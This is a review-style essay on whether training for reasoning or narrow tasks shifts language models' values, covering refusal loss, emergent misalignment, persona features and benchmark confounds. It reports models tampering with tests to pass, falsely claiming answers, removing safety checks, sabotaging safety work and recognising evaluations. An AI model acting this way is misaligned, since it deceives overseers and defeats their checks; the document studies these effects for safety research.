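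However, a large divergence doesn't have to mean worse behaviour, because divergence adds up over all the tokens in a response. If each token contributes 0.5 on average, a 20-token answer has a divergence of 10 and an 800-token answer has one of 400. A model that has learned to write long chains of thought will therefore appear to drift a lot even if it reaches the same verdicts. Kini and colleagues acknowledge the effect of length and describe their measure as a diagnostic, not as proof of a cause. A high value is a good reason to test a model again, but it doesn't show whether the model's values have become better or worse.

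#### What happened to the moral verdicts

The fall in moral accuracy after training on traces looks like the clearest sign in the audit that reasoning training changed a model's ethics. The results for individual models explain how accuracy and refusals can add up to more than 100%:

| Model trained on reasoning traces | Refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1, 1.5B | 100.00% | None reported |
| s1.1, 7B | 72.30% | 19.49% |
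| s1.1, 14B | 75.90% | 31.95% |

The refusal figure is the average of all three models. The accuracy figure averages only the two larger ones and appears to count only the questions they answered. Kini and colleagues used 1,000 short scenarios, so the 7-billion-parameter model, given its refusal rate, answered 277. If it got 54 right, its accuracy was 54/277, or 19.49%, which is exactly the published figure. For the largest model, 77 correct answers out of 241 give 31.95%.

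Both scores are far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between the only two possible verdicts, "wrong" and "not wrong". Either training made these models systematically prefer the wrong answer, or the scoring measured something other than moral judgement. The second seems more likely, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary assistant used as a baseline, scored only 26.39% while refusing almost nothing.

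One possibility is that the models stopped replying in the required format. The prompt asked for a bare verdict, and a model that has learned to write long analyses may never give one. If the scoring treated replies without a clear verdict as refusals, it would have counted those analyses as refusals too. The smallest model's behaviour fits this explanation. When it saw five worked examples before each question, its refusals fell from 100% to zero, although its accuracy was still only 36.9%. Seeing examples of the format would not remove a moral objection to the question. The same examples did not help the two larger models, so format can't fully explain the results.

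The models' answers to news questions are consistent with this. The three models trained on traces supposedly refused about three quarters of the questions about events in 2023, although these questions gave little reason for caution. The prompt required the exact answer alone, which none of the models gave, but in 6% to 10% of cases the correct answer appeared somewhere in a longer reply.

These models also weren't cautious in general. After seeing three examples in which an assistant declined to reveal personal details, they still revealed them about 83% of the time, compared with 22% for the baselines. A model that had become more reluctant to help would have revealed them less often than the baselines. The audit provides evidence that supervised training on traces badly disturbed how these models respond to instructions, including instructions meant to protect people, but almost no evidence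 about what they consider right or wrong.

### Whether the damage can be avoided

If better reasoning necessarily weakened safety, no training method could preserve both. Remedies are therefore a test of the coupling as well as a practical help. Zhu and colleagues designed theirs around the safety direction. During reasoning training, they add a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce. In outline:

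total loss = reasoning loss + λ × (squared movement along the safety direction)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, which applies only in the layers that seem to contain the decision to refuse. The model can change freely in other respects, so it can still learn to reason. In the two-weight example, the penalty pushes training towards the step that leaves refusals unchanged. The network sometimes compensated by moving along the safety direction in layers without a penalty, so the researchers extended the penalty to those layers.

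Zhu and colleagues report that this restored safety in both Qwen2.5 models while preserving their scores on reasoning tests. The method needs pairs of refusing and complying responses to find the safety direction, but the models don't train on them. The original training had improved these models' reasoning only a little, so the result is better evidence that the penalty prevents damage to safety than that it allows a large gain in capability without that damage.

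Yong and Bach used a simpler remedy. They found that adding a small amount of reasoning about safety to the mathematics and code training data was enough to keep models refusing harmful requests. With these examples included, a training update that weakens refusals increases the loss, which doesn't happen with ordinary reasoning data.

Training in the opposite order provides evidence of a real conflict between reasoning and safety. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues took models that could already reason and trained them to be safe. The models became safer but less accurate on reasoning problems, a loss they called the safety tax. This loss also appears to depend on how the safety training is done. In *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), Xue and Mirzasoleiman confined the safety training to a small set of additional weights, and they report that the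 models became safer with little loss of reasoning ability.

These results suggest that reasoning training weakens safety behaviour under some common training methods but not under others. Continued training of Olmo 3.1 raised both its safety and mathematics scores. Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so the conflict might be harder to avoid in larger models, although they also have more room to keep the two skills apart. Developers who train only for correct answers and never measure refusals won't benefit from the methods that avoid the problem.

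### Lost refusals and lost values

Reasoning training may remove the trigger for a model's refusals without otherwise changing its attitude to harm. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's response. Once a model has begun with an apology, a refusal follows almost automatically. A reasoning model begins by analysing the request instead, so it may never produce the apology that leads to a refusal.

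Some of the evidence supports this. The models that Zhu and colleagues trained still recognised harmful requests. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 22.94% of the requests in Yan and colleagues' main test, but to 5% when the user also stated a malicious purpose. So the model still treated an intention to harm as a reason not to help, or at least reacted to words such as "crime".

A model can recognise harm without caring about it, just as a person can know that forging an invoice is wrong and still do it for anyone who asks. Refusal also depends on how the model weighs helping the user against protecting other people, both of which developers want. Training that rewards a model for completing every task could change these priorities without removing either. The model would then refuse less often, even if it judged every act exactly as before.

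The other behaviours in the audit make a purely mechanical explanation for the loss of refusals less convincing. The models trained on traces produced more toxic text even when told to avoid it, and a model can avoid toxic language without refusing. The smaller model in Zhu and colleagues' study also lost 11 points on a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, where a stock apology would not count as a correct answer. Both results suggest damage beyond the refusal habit, though a general decline in following instructions could also produce them.

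A stronger test would check whether a model starts doing harm that nobody asked for, such as forging invoices to balance the accounts. The experiments on interference have counted toxic sentences, answers to harmful requests and verdicts on short scenarios, but none had a model carry out a task like managing accounts.

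## How rewards for solving tasks can change general character

Training can teach a model a new disposition as well as damage an old one. Suppose the shop rewards its bookkeeping model whenever the accounts balance, and the model learns that it can balance any accounts by inventing an expense. It might learn only this trick, or it might also become more likely to lie to customers, or to the shop about its own work, even though training never rewarded those lies.

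### From a loophole to a habit

Reward hacking starts with a check that measures something slightly different from what the designers want. A program can easily test whether accounts balance, but not whether every entry is true. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning procedure gives each attempt an "advantage", which is the number of standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose the accounts are very hard to balance, and 2 of 16 attempts succeed by inventing an expense and earn a reward of 1, while the 14 honest attempts fail and earn 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so each cheating attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and each honest one −0.38. Training therefore makes cheating more likely and honest work less likely.

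If the accounts are easy and 12 of the 14 honest attempts also succeed, the advantage of cheating falls to 0.38, the same as that of honest success. The push towards cheating is therefore seven times stronger when the model can't yet do the task honestly. Greater capability could help because a better model fails less often, but it also finds more loopholes.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) contrasts two explanations for why a habit of cheating at one task might spread to others. On the accumulation account, the weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour, much as training a model on mathematics can disrupt its refusals. On the inference account, the model infers from its training examples what kind of author would write them, and then writes like that author everywhere.

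A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such evidence can build up. Suppose a model starts by assigning a 1% probability that the assistant it is imitating is malicious, and a malicious assistant is ten times as likely as a decent one to write code with a hidden security flaw. Each flawed example multiplies the odds by ten, so the probability rises to 9% after one example, 50% after two and 91% after three. If the user had asked for flawed code to teach a security class, decent and malicious assistants would be equally likely to supply it, and the probability would stay at 1%. Training doesn't literally do this calculation, but the inference account predicts a similar result.

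### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

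The security-course control doesn't give the same result in every model. Nadaf repeated the comparison with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version. The expected difference appeared only in the first training step, when the insecure code pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers.

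In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment to other subjects. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. All the copies trained on wrong answers, and none of those trained on correct ones, became broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

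Losing the tendency to refuse requests can't explain this broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues repeated the training on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which had never received safety training and so rarely refused to begin with. Its misalignment score was 7% before the training, with the misalignment confined to a few narrow areas, but it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version had.

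The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning. The researchers rewarded o3-mini for inaccurate answers in four fields, and it became misaligned on unrelated questions. A reward is only a number, so the model had no malicious text to imitate and must have found the wider pattern in what it already knew. In its chain of thought, it sometimes described itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy persona". A helpful-only version of o3-mini became considerably more misaligned than the ordinary version, so earlier safety training seems to have given some protection.

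Training on ordinary human mistakes appears to be less dangerous. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on flawed code from public repositories and on people's wrong answers to mathematics questions. The versions of the model that still wrote coherently gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time.

### Characters inside the network

If a model learns a character from narrow examples, something inside it should correspond to that character. Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of features, each active only occasionally. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on bad advice. Then they "steered" the model by adding each feature's direction to its activity, to see which features changed its behaviour.

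Of the ten features with the strongest effect, the researchers call the most powerful one the toxic persona. It responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that ask a model to play an unrestricted character. Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The change in its activity also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

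Many of the other features concern sarcasm. Models trained on obviously wrong advice also gave more absurd or satirical answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice. Some of the apparent malice may therefore be closer to playing a comic villain than to adopting a villain's aims. This distinction matters for judging whether the model's values have changed, though it makes little difference to a user who follows the advice.

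The characters probably come from pretraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

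Nadaf tested the link to training by intervening during it. He had the Qwen2.5 model read the same answers after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful, and recorded the difference in internal activity. The differences for four unrelated subjects overlapped heavily even before any harmful training. Removing the shared directions throughout training on bad examples cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But removing the shared directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have kept the model from learning from the examples at all, instead of only stopping the behaviour from spreading.

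Nadaf also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects made the model more broadly misaligned than concentrating it in one. This result is better evidence for the inference account, because someone who gives bad advice about medicine, money, sport and code is more likely to be a bad adviser in general than someone who gives bad advice only about medicine.

#### How easily the effect reverses

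A little further training can largely reverse a learned character. Wang and colleagues retrained the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code, this time on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Similarly brief training on good health advice reduced the score to 0.5%, although this model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Training on an unrelated subject evidently suppressed the general character more than it suppressed the original habit of writing insecure code.

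### When the model really cheats

Training a model on deliberately bad advice is artificial, but reward hacking happens in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues therefore compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family that had been trained on the same programming tasks. One copy had a weak grader that failed to catch it tampering with the tests of its code, and by the end of training it tried to cheat about 80% of the time. The other copy had a stricter grader that caught this tampering, and it almost never cheated.

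Both copies scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the copy that learned to cheat at programming became less honest in other settings. It more often claimed to have answers that it could have obtained only with tools it didn't have. These false claims became more common during its training and less common during the other copy's. The cheating copy was also more willing to remove safety checks when they conflicted with its task. Both copies had practised the same programming tasks, so the difference came from what the grader rewarded, not from the practice itself.

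A study that Anthropic published in late 2025 found a stronger effect. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the experiment. Anthropic's researchers first trained models on factual material about reward hacks, then gave them reinforcement learning tasks that they could hack. The models learned to hack the tasks, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including by trying to sabotage safety work.

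Such timing is suggestive, but many things change together during training. Inoculation prompting provides better evidence of the cause. During training, the prompt tells the model that the user wants misbehaviour, and the model then misbehaves less once that instruction is removed. The Anthropic study found that a version of this method reduced the misalignment that came from reward hacking. The security-course control works in much the same way, because training a model to cheat on request is less likely to teach it that it is a cheat.

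### How far the change spreads

Most studies of emergent misalignment use a few questions and report a single rate. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight behaviours separately, among them deception, discrimination, flattery and invented facts. They trained eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets and tested them on 3,202 items, leaving out any from the subject of the training. For each behaviour, they calculated:

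Δ = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A value of 0 means no change, and a value of 1 means that the model always shows the bad behaviour. For example, if a model deceives in 60% of cases before training and 77% afterwards, Δ is 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43. The averages over the 13 datasets were:

| Model | All behaviours, Δ | Deception, Δ | Refusals, change in points | Capability, change in points |
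|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.3 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −4.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | −2.8 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | +3.8 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | −1.6 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0 | +0.2 |

The two Gemma 3 models refused slightly more often after training but still behaved worse, so here too the effect was distinct from a loss of refusals. Control models, trained on the same prompts with good answers, hardly changed. Larger models were not consistently more or less susceptible.

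Some of the shifts may not involve values. Ministral changed most but also lost the most capability, and a less able model invents more facts without becoming less honest. Gemma 3 4B lost nearly as much capability and changed far less, so lost capability can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3.8-27B may have seemed unaffected only because the training method adjusted just part of its unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

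Narrow training can make one model more deceptive and another more prejudiced, even if both give misaligned answers at the same overall rate, so "character" is a loose description of what changes. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers on average to Betley's eight questions, but their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. Among pairs of trained models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

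### When ordinary training moves values

Common preference training barely changed the stances that Bhatia and colleagues tracked, so the effect in these experiments may not extend to every kind of reward. Those stances mostly reflected the instruction-tuning data, where about 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

When the answers in the preference data differed in stance, the effect depended on the training algorithm. Bhatia and colleagues used three algorithms to train the same small Llama model to prefer supportive answers. On immigration, direct preference optimisation raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.53. SimPO, a variant that largely stops changing the model once the preferred answer leads by a set margin, raised it by 0.15. Proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that penalises a model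 for moving away from its starting point, left it unchanged.

Training can change a model's values when the rewarded and unrewarded answers differ in values and the algorithm allows a large enough change. Reward hacking can easily meet the first condition, because if cheating attempts pass and honest ones fail, training favors dishonest answers over honest ones. Two correct solutions to a mathematics problem usually don't differ in this way.

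#### Teaching one value and getting others

Deliberately teaching a model one value can also give it others that its developers didn't intend. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) studied 15 traits, including empathy, honesty, creativity and deception, in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*. For each trait, they collected pairs of answers from existing preference data where only one answer expressed the trait, and trained eight models to prefer that answer.

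Models also picked up traits related to the one they were taught. Those taught justice expressed fairness, and those taught honesty expressed respect and transparency. Teaching empathy, honesty or respect for the law made the models refuse more harmful requests, and teaching violence or deception made them refuse fewer. Creativity reduced refusals even more than violence or deception did. Teaching any of the 15 traits made the models' language more empathetic and validating, which could encourage users to rely on the models too much. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge stayed almost the same, so values, or at least their expression, can change without a gain in capability.

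However, these effects come mostly from models that had received both the training and a direct instruction to express the trait. In models that were already assistants, the instruction did nearly all the work:

| Model | Neither | Instruction only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B Instruct | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |
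| Mistral Nemo Instruct | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |
| Mistral Nemo base model | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |

The figures are the share of answers to political prompts that expressed the intended trait. Telling a model to be creative can make it more compliant during a conversation without changing its dispositions. The study shows that traits are connected, but it provides less evidence about how training on one trait changes the others.

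### Values inherited through reasoning traces

Developers often train a new model on the reasoning traces in which an earlier model solved problems. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that this can pass the earlier model's values to the new one, even if nobody intends it. The essay draws on the idea that teaching a model to write certain thoughts also teaches it to be the kind of character that would have them.

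Training on these traces can transmit more than skill, even though developers select them because they lead to correct answers. Forethought describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat, then kept only the attempts in which it had not cheated. They removed the instruction and trained another model on the remaining chains of thought. That model became more inclined to hack its rewards, although its training data contained no successful hacks.

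This inheritance may have happened because the filter had removed the cheating but not the thoughts about it. A stricter filter might have caught those thoughts, but stricter filtering may not always be enough. Forethought also describes experiments in which a teacher model's liking for something passed to a student even though other models had screened the data for signs of it.

If the argument is right, data chosen only to improve capability could also pass on values, and a successor might resemble its predecessor for reasons unrelated to how well it reasons. Forethought suspects that developers can override specific, easily noticed behaviours with new training data, but that general attitudes would be harder to change. The essay describes no experiment that follows a value through several generations of commercial models.

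### Rewards for good behaviour

Training a model to be honest in a narrow setting might affect its behavior more broadly, as narrow training in cheating can. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this at OpenAI. They wrote realistic conversations in 12 fields, each calling for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, caution about risks and openness to correction. In one, the user asks about a medical study the assistant cited earlier, which doesn't seem to exist, and a good answer has to withdraw the claim.

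The researchers trained two models with the same amount of computing power. One received OpenAI's standard mix of reinforcement learning tasks. For the other, they replaced 5% of that mix with the new conversations and rewarded the model for showing the traits. The second model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of safety, honesty and health advice, and scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. Thirty of the gains and three of the declines were statistically significant.

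A narrower version of the experiment trained a model only on conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, most of them on other subjects. On programming tasks with no honest solution, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This is close to the reverse of emergent misalignment, since training on good medical advice made the model less likely to cheat at code.

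The reward mattered more than the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten evaluations they compared. The model trained on the traits refused more often on the alignment evaluations (23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the standard model), but this doesn't explain the gains, because it also scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered. It might have become better at detecting tests, though it also improved on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real users' conversations.

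The results also suggest that good character isn't a single quantity. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of only 0.107. That is more than chance would produce, but low enough that a model could easily improve in one respect and get worse in another.

#### Does the good behaviour last?

In the first of two attempts to undo the training, Jagadeesh and colleagues told the models to act as a bad medical adviser. The standard model's average score on health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both models responded equally well to an instruction to be a careful adviser, so the training had made the model harder to steer towards harm without making it resistant to instructions in general.

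They also trained models to give bad medical advice, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. Scores fell by the following amounts:

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Model trained on good traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

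The model trained on good traits learned to give bad medical advice almost as readily as the other model, but much less of the damage spread to other subjects. However, the other model had received no reinforcement learning at all, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a long course of any reinforcement learning might have had the same protective effect.

#### Teaching the reasons

Another approach uses a model's reasoning ability to improve its behaviour. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024, a model learns to reason through a written safety policy before it answers. The researchers reported better behaviour in safety situations unlike those in training. In related work, according to Jagadeesh and colleagues, Anthropic researchers found in 2026 that documents explaining why an AI system should behave in a certain way improved a model more than examples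 of the behaviour alone, and that some of the benefit survived later reinforcement learning.

Both methods may work for the same reason as the security-course control. The reason given for an example affects what the model concludes from it beyond what to do in that one case. Better reasoning could then help the model apply a bad rule to new cases just as much as a good one.

### What newer models can and can't tell us

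Developers' comparisons of successive models may not easily show whether capability improves character. Jagadeesh and colleagues scored several OpenAI models on seven traits and found steady progress from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.5 Thinking, each more capable than the last. The models remained fairly weak on openness to correction and openness about their own reasoning and uncertainty.

This trend doesn't show the effect of capability alone, because OpenAI changed many other things between these models. A new model may have different pretraining data, stricter graders, more safety training and traces from a different predecessor. Any of these could improve or worsen its character, regardless of any change in its reasoning.

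In the researchers' own experiment, replacing 5% of the training mix raised a model's average trait score from 0.406 to 0.607 with no extra computing power. The same model also scored 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on a test of software engineering. These changes came from a small set of conversations and what OpenAI chose to reward in them. An outsider who saw only the two finished models might well credit the more capable model's intelligence for its greater honesty and caution.

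## How to tell a value shift from a change of wording

A model's score on an ethics test can change for reasons that have little to do with ethics. Suppose a shop's bookkeeping model gets extra training in mathematics, and its test results then show fewer recommendations to refund customers. The model may have come to consider keeping the money acceptable. It may also have started writing answers that the scoring program can't read, or have recognised that it is being tested. Researchers can test these explanations separately because they would lead to different results.

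### Seven other explanations for a changed score

| Explanation | What has changed | A test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasing | How the model reacts to particular words in the question | Ask the question in many wordings, with the options in different orders |
| Answer format | Whether the scoring program can find the verdict | Have people read a sample of replies, or show the model examples of the format |
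| Refusal habit | How many questions the model declines | Count refusals separately, and compare verdicts only where both versions answered |
| Reading of the task | Whether the model treats the question as a request for advice, an exam or a textbook game | State the goal explicitly, in several versions |
| Knowledge of the expected answer | How well the model predicts what examiners consider right | Use new situations without a well-known answer, and check what the model does |
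| Expression effect | How skilfully the model pursues the same aims | Give both versions the same help, so that only the choice is left |
| Awareness of being tested | How often the model recognises a test | Put the same choice into ordinary work and into an obvious test |

If the newer bookkeeping model refunds more customers, for example, a researcher can give both versions a complete list of double payments. If they then refund the same number of customers, the earlier difference came from better arithmetic. Greater skill can also make a model look worse. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 can produce weapon designs that GPT-2 can't.

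### How a large shift can vanish

Refusals and unreadable answers can look like a change in values, because many scores count them as if the model had rejected the option. An identity separates the two:

share endorsing an option = share answering × share endorsing it among those who answer

Suppose researchers ask the bookkeeping model 1,000 questions about overpaid bills, before and after its training in mathematics:

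| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a clear answer | 900 | 450 |
| Answers in favour of returning the money | 720 | 360 |
| Share of all questions | 72% | 36% |
| Share of clear answers | 80% | 80% |

In the third row, the overall score halves from 0.72 (0.90 × 0.80) to 0.36 (0.45 × 0.80) only because the model answers half as many questions. The share of its answers in favour of returning the money stays at 80%, so the lower score doesn't show that the model has become less honest. The overall score can also hide a real shift. It stays at 40% if the share of questions answered rises from 50% to 80% while the share of answers in favour of returning the money falls from 80% to 50%.

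Even the share among clear answers can mislead if the model declines some kinds of question more than others. Suppose the model always favours returning the money in 500 easy cases and does so 60% of the time in 500 hard ones, which makes 80% overall. It then declines 400 of the hard cases and still favours returning the money in 60 of the other 100. The overall share rises to 560 of 600 answers, or 93%, although no verdict has changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the two versions on questions that both answered, as Jagadeesh and colleagues did at OpenAI.

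Himmelreich's trolley results show that refusals can explain only part of a gap. GPT-4o said yes to "Should I pull the lever?" in 14% of all responses and about 45% of clear answers. It said yes 99% of the time when the question was whether pulling the lever was permissible, so the wording must have mattered too.

Unusable outputs can also make a comparison impossible. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran InjecAgent, which tests whether an AI agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. The share of usable outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100%, depending on the model. They calculated each score twice, once counting all unusable outputs as successes and once counting them all as failures. If a model gave usable outputs in 38.7% of tests and resisted the attack in 80% of those, its two scores would be 92% and 31%.

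### Changing the words but not the question

Rewording a question without changing its meaning shouldn't drastically change a model's answer. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) applies this standard to surveys of models' values. Models often fail to meet it. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), paraphrasing the prompts left most results unchanged, but reordering the answer options substantially changed the choices of all six models. No order made the models choose as people did, so the conclusion that the models differed from people held regardless of order.

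A single irrelevant word can also change a model's moral verdict. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added emotions to descriptions of everyday situations. For example, someone bought a purebred puppy "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable each act was on a scale from 1 to 7. Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them, by an average of 1.21 and 1.15 points in Qwen3-8B, the most sensitive model. In a second set of cases, adding an emotion reversed the order of reasonable and unreasonable claims up to 20% of the time. People who rated the situations showed no such systematic shift.

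Smaller models generally reacted more strongly than larger ones to mentions of emotions such as fear or anger. If a test mentions these emotions often, a small model will rate the acts described as less acceptable because of those words. A larger model that ignores the words will seem more permissive, even if both models would give the same ratings to neutral descriptions.

These checks are still needed when a model deliberates before answering. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that explicit deliberation makes moral verdicts only slightly more stable.

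### When the circumstances change too

Some changes to a question should change the answer. Someone who would never smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child, and many people would find that reasonable. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how 22 models respond to changes of this kind. They started with 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. They spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned the strangers into family or friends.

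To limit the influence of wording, they asked each question in three forms and with both orders of the options, ten times each. The average of these 60 answers gives the probability of breaking the rule, and the effect of a change is:

shift = P(break the rule | changed dilemma) − P(break the rule | original dilemma)

Most shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. Models that followed rules firmly in the original dilemmas moved about as far as the others. Enabling reasoning made little difference.

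A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of a similar size but a different pattern. People reacted most to personal relationships (12.2 points) and least to explicit benefits (8.3 points), while most models reacted most to explicit benefits. A model could also agree with people on the original dilemmas without reacting as they did to the changes. These comparisons are rough because the survey was small. Every change also added a reason to break the rule, so a shift in that direction doesn't indicate confusion.

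The study suggests that a test for value shift should measure how a model's verdicts change with circumstances, as well as their average. Suppose a model would smuggle medicine for a stranger 20% of the time and for the user's child 30% of the time before training, and 20% and 50% of the time after it. A test that included only the stranger would show no change, although the model now gives family ties much more weight.

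### Benchmarks that track general ability

A more capable model can score higher on an ethics test simply because it knows more about ethics. Ren, Basart and colleagues investigated how common this is in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, then calculated how these scores correlated with the models' scores on safety benchmarks, where higher means safer.

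| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, two capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They tentatively suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to correlate with capability, while tests of conduct don't. One benchmark of social bias contains both kinds of question. The correlation is 76.8% for questions where the passage gives the answer, which are close to reading comprehension, and −37.3% for questions where the passage leaves the answer open.

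Better reasoning could improve both a model's knowledge and its values, so a high correlation doesn't prove that its values stayed the same. But a rise in the ETHICS score can be explained without assuming that the model's values improved. The negative correlations don't prove that greater capability makes a model's values worse, because the more capable chat models of 2024 also differed in training.

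Later findings are more mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025) found that a model's readiness to take dangerous actions was largely unrelated to its general ability as rated by users. Users rated both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet highly, but Gemini was among the models most ready to take such actions and Claude was among the least. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that several other benchmarks report more misbehaviour or vulnerability in more capable models, though it didn't verify those reports.

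The way a benchmark turns answers into a score can decide whether it tracks capability. On R-Judge, which asks models whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between general knowledge and a score that gives equal credit for spotting unsafe and harmless records. The correlation with success on harmless records alone was only 0.16. The official score, called F1, ignores correct answers about harmless records except by penalising false alarms. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets:

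F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With π = 0.527, this is 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. Training that made a model more suspicious of everything could therefore raise its official score without improving its judgement.

#### The same models on a different task

A low score may also mean that a model misunderstood what the test required. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, which scores models' discussions of dilemmas against lists of points written by philosophers. Llama 3.1 8B's discussions covered only 53.5% of these points. When Zhu and Lazar asked it to write such lists instead, its lists covered 86.2% of them. The best of the larger models, Claude Opus 4.6, rose from 70.9% to 89.0%.

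It is easier to score well with a list because a model can mention everything, and knowing the relevant considerations isn't the same as weighing them sensibly. Still, the gap between the small and the large model shrank from 17 points to 3 when the task changed, so much of the apparent advantage in moral reasoning was an advantage in giving the kind of answer the test rewards. Games from economics textbooks have the same problem.

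### Tests that a model recognises

Models sometimes notice that they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised alignment tests and often understood their exact purpose. If a more capable model recognises more tests and behaves better in them, its score will rise even if its behaviour in ordinary use has not changed.

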